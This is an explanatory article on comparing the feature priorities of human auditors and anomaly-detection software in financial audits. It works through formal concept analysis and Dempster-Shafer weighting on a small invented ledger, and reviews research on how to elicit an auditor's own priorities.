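# Comparing an Algorithm's Categories with a Human Expert's in Auditing and the Supervision of Algorithms

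## Why auditors would compare their categories with an algorithm's

More and more auditors use software to pick out unusual transactions in company accounts. Auditors and software both sort transactions into categories, and both rely more on some features, such as the amount or the accounts involved, than on others. Their priorities may differ. Since 2022 a group of researchers in Amsterdam, several of them affiliated with the audit firm KPMG, has proposed expressing both sets of priorities in the same mathematical form, so that people can compare them, combine them, and use the result to supervise the software. The proposal draws on formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that derives categories from a table of objects and their features, and on Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns weight to sets of possibilities as well as single ones.

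### The audit and the journal entry

In a financial audit, an independent expert examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present a true and fair picture and comply with accounting standards and the law. Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues (2022) describe the many choices behind that opinion in *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory*. The auditor divides the company into legal entities, branches and departments, and its activity into cycles such as payroll or the chain from order to cash. The company makes assertions about each account, for instance that the debts customers owe it exist, or that the stated value is right. The auditor chooses a mix of procedures for each assertion, from testing internal controls to drawing samples, and then weighs all the confirming and disconfirming evidence to reach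 one judgement.

Auditors have no precise guidelines for gathering this evidence or combining it. They draw on training, experience and knowledge of the industry, and do not always record what they drew on. They therefore seldom write down which features of a transaction matter most to them, so their priorities are hard to compare with an algorithm's.

Much of the evidence consists of journal entries. A journal entry records a transfer between accounts by debiting some and crediting others, with equal total debits and credits. A company that pays 50 euros for printer paper debits office expenses and credits its bank account. Entries can be more complicated. One in the small invented ledger that Boersma and colleagues use as an example debits 400 to cost of sales and credits 300 to revenue and 100 to inventory.

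Someone falsifying accounts usually has to post an entry to do it, and International Standard on Auditing 240 requires auditors to test whether ledger entries are appropriate. But a single client's ledger for one year holds thousands to hundreds of thousands of postings, according to *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026), and an audit team can look closely at only a few.

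### What the software picks out

The older way to choose those few entries is with fixed rules. A program flags entries with questionable keywords, entries from people who had no authority to post them, or a suspicious number of postings just below an approval limit. Schultz and Tropmann-Frick observed in *Autoencoder Neural Networks versus External Auditors* (2020) that the rules then in use mostly checked only a few attributes of an entry. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues write in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) that the tests look for patterns experts already know, and that the resulting lists are often so long that the auditor must spend considerable further effort on them.

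A machine-learning detector instead learns what most entries look like, scores each one by how badly it fits, and ranks them by score. The auditor works down from the top of the ranking until time runs out.

Audit firms are starting to use such tools, and their supervisors are paying attention. AFM's *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025), a report from the Dutch regulator, covers both generative AI and older tools. The good practice it lists includes relevant and reliable input data, controlled introduction of the tool, and follow-up on its findings. Nyenrode's *AI in auditing* (2026), a June opinion piece from a Dutch business university, describes firms as increasingly building AI into their audits and discusses what this means for professional scepticism. In KPMG's *The far reaching impact of artificial intelligence on audit*, Marcel Boersma, a senior manager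 at the firm and first author of the 2022 paper, warns that auditors may rely too heavily on these systems without a deep understanding of their limits.

A detector can score well while finding almost only one kind of anomaly. This limit is easy to miss, and it is the best practical reason for the comparison. Gronewald and colleagues planted five kinds of anomaly in four real client ledgers and ran nine detectors over them. On the largest ledger, of 279,975 postings, three of the detectors each placed on average 98 planted anomalies among the first 100 entries, which is close to perfect by the usual measures. But at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single kind, postings to an account that nobody had used before. An auditor working through that list would have checked the same risk almost a hundred times and seen almost none of the extreme amounts, odd payment periods and unusual pairings of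 accounts that were also in the ledger. Another detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds.

The way the researchers prepared the data was part of the cause. They gave every account its own column in the table the detectors read, so a never-used account stood out. For the account on the other side of the posting, they recorded mainly how often it occurs, and the detectors largely missed never-used accounts there. The two irregularities are nearly the same, but which one reached the top of the list depended on an encoding decision that an auditor reading the ranking would never see. The anomalies were artificial, and a real ledger will hold a different mix, so the exact proportions mean little outside the experiment. But the dependence on hidden choices is probably general, since every detector needs some encoding and some assumption about what makes an entry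 odd.

Auditors also often use tests that someone else built. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports on research by Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold, Justin Leiby and Joseph Brazel that compared developing a data-analytic test with inheriting one. Brazel advises firms to write down how a test was developed and give that record to whoever will use it. Firms could pass on a short statement of which features the tool relies on and how heavily.

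### Different questions, different categories

The Amsterdam group calls such a statement an *interrogative agenda*, or agenda for short. The term comes from formal philosophy, where it means the set of questions that a person wants to settle before forming a belief or making a decision. In *Flexible categorization using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory*, Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues (2024) add that expertise shows in how good those questions are. For someone sorting transactions, a question amounts to a feature of the data, such as how much of an entry goes through the tax account. The person's agenda is then the set of features they treat as relevant, and they ignore the rest. An algorithm's agenda is the set of features on which its output depends.

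People with different agendas sort the same things differently. *Outlier detection using flexible categorisation and interrogative agendas* (Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a retail business's sales records. Someone looking for fraud will single out quite different transactions as unusual from someone looking for outstanding sales staff to reward. An exceptionally large sale may turn up in both searches, but the first person would investigate it and the second would consider a bonus.

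An auditor and an algorithm can flag the same entry for reasons that have little in common, so matching lists of flagged entries are weak evidence that their agendas match.

Auditors differ among themselves in the same way. One who is working on the tax department's books will care about revenue, tax and fixed assets, while a colleague on the human resources side looks at personnel expenses and other expenses. An auditor who distrusts one department will also give more weight to the accounts it uses. Boersma and colleagues start from the idea that experienced auditors regroup the evidence into categories that may be very different from the headings under which the company presents its figures, and that they compare items within their own categories to judge whether the evidence as a whole is consistent. They argued in 2022 that existing software mostly catches single odd entries and gives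 little help with this larger task.

Adding a single feature can change how an auditor categorises an entry. In the invented ledger of twelve types of entry, the one described above takes three quarters of its credit side from revenue and one quarter from inventory. An auditor who sorts the twelve by tax, revenue and other expenses will group it with several others that are identical on those features. A second auditor who adds inventory to the agenda will put it in a category of its own. If small categories are the sign of something unusual, the first auditor will pass over this entry and the second will check it.

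Using every feature avoids missing outliers, but more features make finer categories, and in fine enough categories almost everything looks unusual. According to the 2024 framework paper, a smaller agenda of features can find outliers with fewer false alarms, but anyone who doubts that it is sufficient should use the full set to avoid missing any. Choosing an agenda is therefore part of the expert's skill, and the software's designers must make the same choice because no setting is neutral.

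### The proposal and its status

The idea of comparing an expert's agenda with a machine's developed in stages. In 2022 Boersma and colleagues focused mainly on people. They modelled several auditors with different agendas who deliberate to reach a joint agenda, either by keeping only the features they all care about or by pooling every feature that any of them cares about. They applied the model to the twelve-entry ledger but left detecting abnormal entries with it, and testing it against existing techniques, to future work.

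*A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (Acar, De Domenico and colleagues, 2023) introduced agendas learned by a machine. Its starting point is that the right agenda for a task is often unknown beforehand. A grocer and a political analyst would group the same people by different features, and it may not be obvious which features best suit a new purpose. The method runs an existing sorting algorithm under many agendas and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. In the paper's example, a table lists eight types of apple and one customer's likes and dislikes, from which the method might learn that sweetness matters most to that customer. Acar and colleagues close by noting that agendas learned this way could be compared or merged with those of experts.

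The outlier-detection paper, published in *Decision Support Systems* in 2024, tested the method on 27 benchmark datasets, none of which is a company ledger. The closest is a file of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The example that the authors explain at length concerns mammograms. They say they intend to apply the algorithms to auditing, and would work with domain experts to check how well the algorithms perform there.

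Later in 2024, Boersma and colleagues wrote in the framework paper that agendas learned by an algorithm can be compared or aggregated with those of human experts. They said this is especially important in auditing, where human supervision of algorithms "is necessary for ethical and legal reasons", but did not specify which laws and professional standards they had in mind. In the conclusion, they list the comparison with experts among the directions for future research.

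The comparison is an untested proposal. None of the four papers reports a trial with auditors. The three people whose agendas appear in the worked examples are invented, as are the weights they give to tax or revenue, and nobody in this line of work has yet published a real auditor's agenda. No later study seems to have tested the proposal with auditors either. When Gronewald and colleagues reviewed machine learning for journal entries in October 2026, they listed only one comparison with auditors' judgement, the 2020 study by Schultz and Tropmann-Frick, which is older than the proposal.

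That study is the closest thing to a test. It compared the entries that two experienced auditors had tagged by hand with those flagged by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary entries and so rebuilds unusual ones badly. The network recovered most of the tagged entries and found anomalous ones that the auditors had overlooked. These results are encouraging for the use of such detectors, and the study shows that auditors will produce a benchmark. But it compares only which entries were flagged, not why. Where the two lists agree, the network and the auditors may still have relied on different features, as in the case of the large retail sale. Where they disagree, the lists alone don't show whether an auditor was careless or was looking for something else. Two years later, *XAI in the Audit Domain* (Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick, 2022) turned to explaining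 an autoencoder's output on journal entries. Such an explanation provides the network's half of a comparison, but the auditor's half would still be missing.

### Two kinds of audit

A financial audit is a professional's examination of a company's accounts, perhaps with an algorithm's help. In work on AI, "audit" now also commonly means an examination of the algorithm itself. *WeAudit* (2025) is an example of this second kind. The researchers had ordinary users probe generative AI for problems, collected 164 reports from them, and interviewed people who build such systems in industry.

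Comparing agendas could help with both auditing and the supervision of algorithms. Suppose the comparison showed that a detector gives almost no weight to the account on the other side of a posting, while the audit team gives it a good deal. The team would know to check those accounts by other means before signing an opinion. Whoever examines the detector could report a specific fault to its makers, or at least ask them a specific question.

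## How a choice of features produces categories

An agenda affects an audit only through the categories it produces. Formal concept analysis, which the German mathematician Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, provides a fixed procedure for deriving these categories. The procedure always produces the same categories from the same table of data and the same features. It is short enough to carry out by hand on Boersma and colleagues' invented ledger of twelve business processes and six accounts.

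### From the ledger to a table of shares

A business process here is a type of bookkeeping entry, and the shares in which it credits and debits accounts define it. Take the earlier example, a debit of 400 to cost of sales against credits of 300 to revenue and 100 to inventory. With the credited accounts on the left, it becomes:

0.75 revenue + 0.25 inventory ⇒ 1 cost of sales

The researchers then write credits as negative numbers and debits as positive ones. Each process gets a number between −1 and 1 for every account, with 0 for accounts it does not touch. The entry above is a7 in their table:

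| Process | Tax | Revenue | Cost of sales | Personnel expenses | Inventory | Other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a4 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a5 | −0.05 | −0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| a7 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| a8 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
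| a9 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a10 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a11 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| a12 | −0.17 | −0.83 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

This table leaves out the amounts. Process a1 moves 100 and a8 moves 150, yet their rows are identical, and an entry for ten million with the same shares would also have the same row. An auditor could not use this table to find extreme amounts. Boersma and colleagues noted in 2022 that users could add other features, such as the value, time or location of a transaction.

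### Cutting the shares into intervals

Formal concept analysis needs a *formal context*, a table of yes-or-no answers that records which objects have which features. The researchers therefore first have to convert numerical values, such as a tax share of −0.25, into yes-or-no answers, a step called *conceptual scaling*. They use the simplest kind, dividing the range from −1 to 1 into equal intervals and treating falling within an interval as a feature.

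With five intervals, the boundaries are at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each account now supplies five features, and every process has exactly one of the five. The ledger becomes a formal context of 12 objects and 30 features. An agenda always includes all five of an account's features or none of them, so {tax} can stand for all five tax features.

This step already loses some detail. The tax share of a4 (−0.25) falls in the second interval, but those of a5 (−0.05) and a12 (−0.17) fall in the middle one, together with those of all the processes that don't involve the tax account. Someone who wants to know whether an entry involves tax at all would need a different scale, perhaps a single yes-or-no feature, which would separate a4, a5, a10 and a12 from the other eight processes.

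### Finding the categories

A *category*, or formal concept, is a pair (B, Y), where B is a set of processes and Y is a set of features. Y contains exactly the features that all the processes in B share, and B contains exactly the processes that have every feature in Y. We can find a category by starting with any set of processes, listing the features they all share, and then collecting every process that has all those features.

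Suppose an auditor's agenda is {tax}. The only feature a4 has is a tax share in the second interval. No other process has that feature, so a4 forms a category by itself. a10 also forms its own category, because it is the only process in the first interval. The other ten processes, including a1, fall in the middle interval and form a third category. The definition also produces a category of all twelve processes, which have no tax feature in common, and an empty category, since no process falls in all five intervals at once.

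These five categories, ordered from narrow to broad, make up the *concept lattice* for {tax}. Its diagram has the full set at the top, three categories side by side below it, and the empty category at the bottom. People usually write each object and feature only once in such a diagram to avoid clutter. *Assessing Semantic Annotation Activities with Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) explains that a category's members are the objects on all the paths leading down from it, and its features are those on all the paths leading up.

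A second auditor, with the agenda {tax, revenue, other expenses}, gets fifteen categories from the same table. Some are broad, such as the pair a6 and a10, the only processes that don't affect revenue, and others are narrow. A process can belong to several categories, some inside others, whereas ordinary clustering methods usually put each item in only one cluster. The smallest category that contains a process, called its *group*, is the most useful for spotting unusual processes. Groups never overlap, because each process falls in only one interval per account.

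| Agenda | Groups with several members | Processes alone in their group |
|---|---|---|
| {tax} | all except a4 and a10 | a4, a10 |
| {tax, revenue, other expenses} | {a1, a2, a5, a7, a8} and {a3, a11, a12} | a4, a6, a9, a10 |
| all six accounts | {a1, a5, a8} | the other nine |

Standard scores measure how closely two groupings agree, but this ledger is small enough to compare them directly. Both auditors single out a4 and a10 because of their tax shares. Only the second separates a6, which credits inventory and posts nothing to revenue. One of a1 and a2 debits cost of sales and the other debits personnel expenses, but the second auditor still cannot tell them apart because neither account is on the agenda.

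### The mismatch over a9

The second auditor also singles out a9, but only because two of the researchers' tables disagree. In the ledger, a9 credits 250 to revenue and debits 250 to cost of sales, but the table of shares they derived from it assigns the debit to other expenses. The 2022 version has the same mismatch.

If the ledger is right, a9 has the same shares as a1 and a8. It then joins the second auditor's largest group, which grows to six members, and nothing about it looks unusual. With all six accounts, it joins a1, a5 and a8. The first auditor would not notice the difference, because a9 has no tax share in either table.

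In the table of shares, the entry that only the second auditor caught is a copying error, but a reader could easily mistake it for an odd transaction that the first auditor missed. The error doesn't affect the mathematics, but the same thing could happen with real data. An isolated entry is therefore worth checking against the original ledger before anyone treats a disagreement as a difference in expertise.

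The researchers define entries with the same shares as the same business process, whatever their amounts, so a1, a8 and the corrected a9 are one process listed three times. Merging them would shrink their group without any change in the company's bookkeeping. A process that a company posts ten thousand times a year would also count as one object, just like a process it posts once. Anyone who uses small groups as a sign of rarity first needs to decide whether to count types of entry or individual postings.

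### Why more features make finer categories

Adding an account to an agenda can split a group but never merge two, as Boersma and colleagues proved in 2022. A category consists of all the processes that have certain features. When the agenda grows, those features are still available, so every old category remains, and new ones may appear. Process a7 is in a group of ten under {tax}, in a group of five under the second agenda, and alone when the agenda includes all six accounts.

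Suppose an auditor checks every process that is alone in its group. The auditor checks two processes under {tax}, four under the second agenda, and nine of the twelve with all six accounts. Adding an account to an agenda can never take a process off the list, so it never creates a new miss or removes a false alarm. The same holds if the auditor checks every process in groups up to any fixed size.

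A list that includes nine of the twelve processes hardly narrows the search, and an anomaly on it could still go unchecked.

Boersma and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their outlier-detection method to mammogram data. The agenda containing every feature gave many entries a high outlier degree, which is the score for having few similar objects. Differences between the final scores came largely from a few agendas of two features each.

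### Giving weight to sets of features

So far each account has been either on the agenda or off it, which makes the agenda *crisp*. An auditor may instead think that tax matters most, that revenue matters too, and that the other accounts deserve some attention. To represent this, Boersma and colleagues use a *weighted agenda*, a *mass function* that assigns each set of accounts a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. A crisp agenda is the special case in which one set gets all the weight.

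They give three invented auditors these weights:

| Auditor | Weights |
|---|---|
| First | {tax} 0.6; all six accounts 0.4 |
| Second | {tax} 0.5; {tax, revenue} 0.3; all six accounts 0.2 |
| Third | {tax, revenue, other expenses} 0.9; all six accounts 0.1 |

The mass function assigns each weight to a set of accounts. The second auditor's 0.3 supports sorting by tax and revenue together, and the function does not divide it between the two. The main reason to use Dempster-Shafer theory here is that a list of importance scores, one per account, could not show that someone cares about a combination.

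All three auditors leave some weight on the full set of accounts, as a precaution against ignoring anything relevant.

They also offer a formula for an auditor who rates each account separately, in which the weight of a set is the sum of its members' ratings. As printed, it does not give a mass function. Each of the six accounts belongs to 32 of the 64 possible sets, so if the ratings add up to 1, the weights add up to 32. Anyone using the formula would have to divide each weight by 32.

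### Getting back to a single set of categories

A weighted agenda produces a range of categorisations, each with its own weight, but the auditor needs a single one. The easiest solution is to take the feature set with the most weight and discard the rest. The second auditor would then sort by tax alone, even though half the weight is on sets that include revenue.

Boersma and colleagues propose a *stability method* instead. A category's score is the total weight of all the agendas under which it exists, and the method keeps the categories whose score reaches a chosen threshold. (An older measure by Sergei Kuznetsov, also called stability, estimates how well a category withstands changes to the features.)

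With a threshold of 0.5, the first auditor ends up with exactly the categories for {tax}. The category containing only a4 exists under {tax} and also under the full set, because larger agendas keep all the categories of smaller ones, so it scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The category containing just a7 exists only under the full set, so it scores 0.4 and falls below the threshold, as does every other category that {tax} alone cannot produce.

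The second auditor's result is less secure because it depends on the exact threshold. The category containing only a6 exists under {tax, revenue} and under the full set, so it scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and just reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.51, the category would disappear and a6 would rejoin a group with nine others. Lowering the threshold either makes the categories finer or leaves them unchanged, but the method doesn't determine which threshold is right.

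With only two weighted sets, much of the information in the weights goes unused. The first auditor could give {tax} any weight from 0.51 to 1 and get the same categories. At 0.49 the full set would pass the threshold, and the number of processes standing alone would rise from two to nine. An auditor is unlikely to know their priorities to within 0.02, so it would be sensible to try several thresholds before relying on the result.

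The final step of the 2024 version adds every overlap between the surviving categories, even those that scored 0, so that the categories form a lattice. For example, an auditor might give 0.5 to {tax} and 0.5 to {revenue}. One surviving category then contains the ten processes with little or no tax, and another contains a6 and a10. Their overlap, a6 alone, exists under neither agenda and scores 0, but the method adds it. The result is the categorisation for {tax, revenue}, a set to which this auditor gave no weight. The auditor may well want this result, but it does not follow from the scores.

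Another approach turns the weights on sets into an importance score for each account and feeds those scores to a clustering program. This gives flat groups instead of a hierarchy, and it requires choosing how to convert the weights. One standard method, the pignistic transformation, divides each set's weight equally among its members. For the first auditor, tax then scores 0.67 and every other account 0.067, a ratio of ten to one. The plausibility transformation instead adds up the weights of all the sets that contain an account and rescales the totals, which gives scores of 0.33 and 0.13, a ratio of two and a half to one.

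### How many intervals, and how many agendas

The choice of five intervals was arbitrary, and it affects which processes look unusual. Under {tax}, with three intervals, only a10 is alone in its interval. With five, a4 is alone too. With seven, a4 shares an interval with a12, and with thirteen it is alone again.

Adding accounts always makes the categories finer, but adding intervals may not, because the boundaries move and processes that were apart can come together. Such merging is impossible only if all the old boundaries remain, as when going from five intervals to fifteen. An even number of intervals has another drawback, because zero, by far the most common value in the table, falls exactly on a boundary.

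In their outlier-detection experiments, Boersma and colleagues tried between 10 and 100 intervals on most datasets, and the best number varied widely. For the card payment data, it was 70 when the algorithm gave all agendas equal weight and 11 when it learned the weights. They reported the best run in each case, but identifying that run requires knowing which payments were fraudulent, which an auditor starting on a new ledger does not know.

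Those experiments also divided the range between a feature's smallest and largest values into equal intervals. This could work badly for amounts of money. If a ledger's largest entry is ten million and there are a hundred intervals, each is about 100,000 wide, and most everyday entries will probably fall in the first one.

Another difficulty is that the number of possible agendas doubles with every added feature. Six accounts allow 64 agendas, and twenty allow more than a million. If the toy ledger's 30 interval features could enter an agenda separately, there would be over a billion. No algorithm can try them all on a ledger with hundreds of accounts, so the researchers consider only some.

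Boersma and colleagues used single features, pairs of features and the full set in their experiments. For the six accounts of the toy ledger, that would leave 22 candidate agendas. The agenda {tax, revenue, other expenses} is not one of them because it has three members. An algorithm with this restriction could never arrive at that auditor's agenda, however well it suited the data, and a comparison would show a disagreement caused by the designers' restriction. Boersma and colleagues also suggest using expert knowledge to choose the candidates, which would avoid this problem if the auditor's sets were on the list.

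## Recording the expert's agenda

Boersma and colleagues used invented auditors, so a comparison with a real expert has to begin by obtaining a working auditor's agenda. A researcher could ask the auditor to list the accounts that matter or to give each account a weight. The researcher could also have the auditor sort sample transactions into groups, or infer the auditor's priorities from decisions in old audit files. Asking takes less time, but the answers depend on how well the auditor knows their own priorities. Sorting tasks and old files show what the auditor does, but they are harder to interpret.

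These methods capture different parts of a judgement. Bonner (1990) divides a judgement into choosing the relevant cues, measuring them, and weighting and combining them, and points out that an experienced auditor's knowledge may help with some parts and not others. A list of accounts shows only which cues the auditor chose, and adding weights shows how much each cue counts. Neither records how the auditor reads a value, such as whether a tax share of 5 per cent counts as "some tax" or as practically none.

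### Asking for a list

An auditor who names tax and revenue, and is certain that nothing else matters, has a crisp agenda, which puts the whole weight of 1 on the set {tax, revenue}.

Most auditors will be less certain. Suppose one says that these two accounts matter, with confidence 0.6. Boersma and colleagues would put 0.6 on {tax, revenue} and the remaining 0.4 on the set of all accounts. In general, for a set Y, a confidence α and the full set X, the mass function is

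m(Y) = α and m(X) = 1 − α,

with 0 on every other set.

They put the remainder on the full set as a precaution, assuming that an auditor who doubts the short list will prefer the finest categories available.

This assumption is reasonable for someone whose main fear is missing a fraud, but less so for an auditor with two days for the job. In the invented ledger, the finest categories put nine of the twelve processes in groups of their own, and a busy auditor may well prefer a shorter, incomplete list. Dempster-Shafer theory normally uses weight on the full set to express ignorance, but here that weight expresses a preference for sorting by every account, so the formula does not distinguish an expert who is unsure from one who would use every account.

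The interviewer could tell them apart with one follow-up question: "If this list is incomplete, what would you add?" If the auditor would add only inventory, the 0.4 should go on {tax, revenue, inventory}. Similar questions could produce a more detailed agenda, such as 0.5 on {tax}, 0.3 on {tax, revenue} and 0.2 on all accounts. The interviewer would ask which account the auditor would keep if only one were allowed, which they would add next, and then how they would divide 100 points among the resulting lists.

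### Asking for weights

Auditors can weight items by dividing points among them. *A Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Implementation Evaluation of Internal Control Effectiveness Judgments* concerns the American law that made auditors and managers evaluate a company's controls over its financial reporting. Auditors and managers judged several cases and divided 100 points among six cues to show how far they had relied on each. A researcher could ask auditors to divide the points among accounts instead.

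Turning such ratings into a mass function takes an extra step, because the framework paper's formula gives weights that add up to too much, as in the six-account ledger. With v(y) for the rating of account y, the formula is:

m(Y) = sum of v(y) over all y in Y.

Two accounts, rated 0.7 and 0.3, are enough to show the problem. The total should be 1, as Boersma and colleagues also require in their outlier-detection paper, but it comes to 2:

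| Set | Weight by the formula | Weight after halving |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 0 |
| {tax} | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| {revenue} | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| {tax, revenue} | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

Each rating enters the total twice, once for the account alone and once for the pair. With n features, each rating enters 2^(n−1) times, because each of the other n − 1 features can be in or out of the set, so the divisor is 2^(n−1).

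The corrected formula still records the auditor's ratings poorly. Whatever the ratings, it never gives any set more weight than the full set, and even an account rated at zero belongs to sets that together hold half the total weight. The stability method keeps a category if the agendas that produce it have enough combined weight. At the threshold of 0.5 that Boersma and colleagues use in their example, it therefore keeps every category that any single account can produce, and the overlaps between those categories give the finest categorisation of all. An auditor who gives all 100 points to tax ends up with the same categories as one who divides them equally. Raising the threshold to 0.51 hardly helps, because the categories produced by any account with at least two points still survive.

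A simpler method would put each rating on the account by itself, so that {tax} gets 0.7 and {revenue} gets 0.3. These weights add up to 1 without correction. If the auditor has only 0.8 confidence in the ratings as a whole, the weights become 0.56 and 0.24, with 0.2 on the full set. This conversion assumes the accounts matter separately. An auditor who looks for unusual pairings of tax and revenue needs to be able to rate the pair.

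### Having the auditor sort transactions

Some auditors will find it easier to sort transactions than to explain how. The researcher can give them a sample, ask them to group similar transactions, and look for the agenda that would produce those groups.

How much researchers can learn about an expert's agenda depends heavily on the sample. Suppose an auditor receives a1, a4, a8 and a10 from the invented ledger, puts a1 and a8 together, and leaves the other two apart. When the researchers use five intervals, a4 differs from a1 only on tax, so tax must be on the agenda. But a1 and a8 are identical on every account, so grouping them gives no information about the other five accounts, and all 32 agendas that include tax fit the result.

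Now suppose the sample is a1, a2, a3, a4 and a6, and the auditor separates only a4. Keeping a1 with a2 rules out cost of sales and personnel expenses, on which the two differ. Keeping a1 with a6 rules out revenue and inventory, and keeping it with a3 rules out other expenses. The only agenda left is {tax}, which gets a weight of 1. Five well-chosen transactions are enough here to identify the agenda exactly, provided the auditor sorts with perfect consistency.

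Real auditors will not be so consistent, and often no agenda will reproduce their groups. The researcher could then score each candidate agenda by counting the pairs of transactions that it and the auditor both group together or both keep apart, and divide each score by the sum of all the scores to get a mass function. The researcher could also treat the auditor's groups as labels and run the learning method of Acar and colleagues on them. Either way, the researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results, since different rules will give different weights.

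A sorting task can also expose badly chosen intervals. An auditor who cares whether an entry involves tax at all might group a5, which has a 5 per cent tax share, with a4 rather than with a1. No agenda can produce this grouping with five intervals, because a1 and a5 fall in the same interval for every account.

### Inferring priorities from past decisions

Old audit files record decisions that auditors made about real clients under real deadlines. A researcher can fit a statistical model that predicts from an entry's features whether the auditor selected it for closer examination. The weights are the sizes of each feature's influence, rescaled to sum to 1. A model that treats features one at a time puts all the weight on single accounts, so the researcher has to include combinations deliberately.

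The main difficulty is that features are correlated. In the invented ledger, all but one of the processes that debit cost of sales also credit revenue. If an auditor had examined those entries closely, the file would not show which of the two accounts had prompted the scrutiny. Files also mix the auditor's own priorities with a manager's instructions and tests that somebody else designed. A sorting task avoids these problems because the researcher chooses the cases, but the auditor knows that the answer has no consequences.

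### Do people know what they rely on?

The most careful recent evidence comes from a field other than auditing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), Americans made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights they had inferred from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

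Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding those participants lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People who had only seen someone else's choices were less accurate about that person's weights than the person was, so asking seems to provide information that an observer cannot get from the decisions alone. Participants were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had used a shortcut. This is a reason for caution about mass functions, whose main advantage over simple ratings is that they can record combinations.

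These were ordinary people choosing what they liked, and they could see all nine attributes as they chose. An auditor has to judge evidence and may need to remember which of several hundred accounts influenced that judgment.

The evidence from auditing is older and less encouraging. Mock and Turner (1981), in *Internal accounting control evaluation and auditor judgment*, gave nearly 200 auditors from one firm a detailed case about a company whose internal controls had improved, and asked them how many items to check in each of four tests. In one version of the experiment, the auditors also stated how much they were relying on the company's controls. More reliance should mean smaller samples. But for the three tests where the improved controls were relevant, the correlations between stated reliance and sample size were only −0.23, −0.30 and −0.14, and none was statistically significant. This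 is weak evidence that the auditors misjudged themselves, because there were only 31 to 34 of them per test and each may have read the four-point reliance scale differently, but it does suggest that a single stated priority is a poor guide to what an auditor will do.

The post-Sarbanes-Oxley study did not find that people with more experience had more insight into which cues they relied on, so a researcher should not trust an expert's account of those cues just because the expert is senior.

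The best check is to combine the methods. The researcher can write down the agenda the auditor states, use it to predict how the auditor will sort a fresh sample, and compare the prediction with the result. If the auditor leaves inventory off the list but keeps setting aside entries that involve it, the researcher can show the auditor those entries and ask why. Some auditors will add inventory to the list. Others may have been responding to something the table doesn't include, such as the wording of a description. If an auditor cannot explain the pattern, the inferred agenda is probably better, with a note that the auditor never stated it.

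### When auditors disagree

Even a faithful record of one auditor's agenda may say little about what other auditors would do. Mock and Turner's results show how far apart colleagues can be. These are the figures for auditors who saw the same evidence of fairly good controls and received no special guidance:

| Test | Planned sample | Average recommendation | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
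| Comparing packing slips with invoices | 150 | 94 | 175 |
| Checking prices | 75 | 84 | 160 |
| Checking postings | 100 | 76 | 175 |
| Confirming balances with customers | 439 | 394 | 461 |

In all four tests, the gap was larger than the average, even though all these people worked for the same firm and read the same file. Mock and Turner expected more guidance to bring the recommendations closer together, but it did not do so consistently.

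Part of the explanation may be that the auditors had different agendas. Of the 28 who described the purpose of the packing-slip test, seven thought it was meant to find errors in the amounts, nine thought it was meant to check whether a control was working, and twelve thought it was meant to do both. Someone who saw only the sample sizes would not have known about this difference.

In *Assessing Control Risk*, Morton and Felix (1990) call this a lack of agreement "in principle", a term from earlier work by Einhorn. Auditors agree in principle when they share an understanding of what evidence to collect and how to weigh it, and they agree "in fact" when they reach the same assessment. Comparing agendas is one way to measure agreement in principle, but a panel of auditors could all leave out the same important account. Morton and Felix warn that consensus does not imply accuracy, because nobody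 generally knows the correct decision at each stage of an audit.

Yetton and Zimmer (1982) found that auditors' dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity also affected how they rated the controls over a payroll system. An auditor's agenda may therefore reflect the auditor's personality as well as the client's risks. The more experienced auditors in the study agreed with one another slightly less, although other research had found a weak effect in the opposite direction.

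Disagreement can also come from the transactions. In social science, researchers often have several people, called coders, sort texts into categories. *Using Machine Learning to Support Qualitative Coding in Social Science* (Chen, Drouhard and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 41 people sorted 45 tweets about Hillary Clinton into five categories, after experienced coders had sorted the same tweets. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the 41 newcomers averaged 0.63 for tweets that the experienced coders had agreed on and considered clear, and 0.38 for tweets that they had disagreed on and considered ambiguous. Some items are hard to categorize, and a new group of people will tend to disagree about the same ones.

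The result comes from tweets, but it suggests a useful check for journal entries. If two auditors disagree about an entry, a researcher can show it to several others. If they also split, the entry probably fits more than one category, and the researcher should not count it heavily against either auditor or an algorithm. If they all side with one auditor, the other may have an unusual agenda or may have been careless. Chen and colleagues left out tweets that the experienced coders first disagreed about but later considered clear, partly because most of those disagreements came from inattention.

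Their software can also find informative entries by training one model on each coder's decisions and then looking for unsorted items on which the two models make different predictions with high confidence. An audit firm could use the same method to choose which transactions its auditors should sort next.

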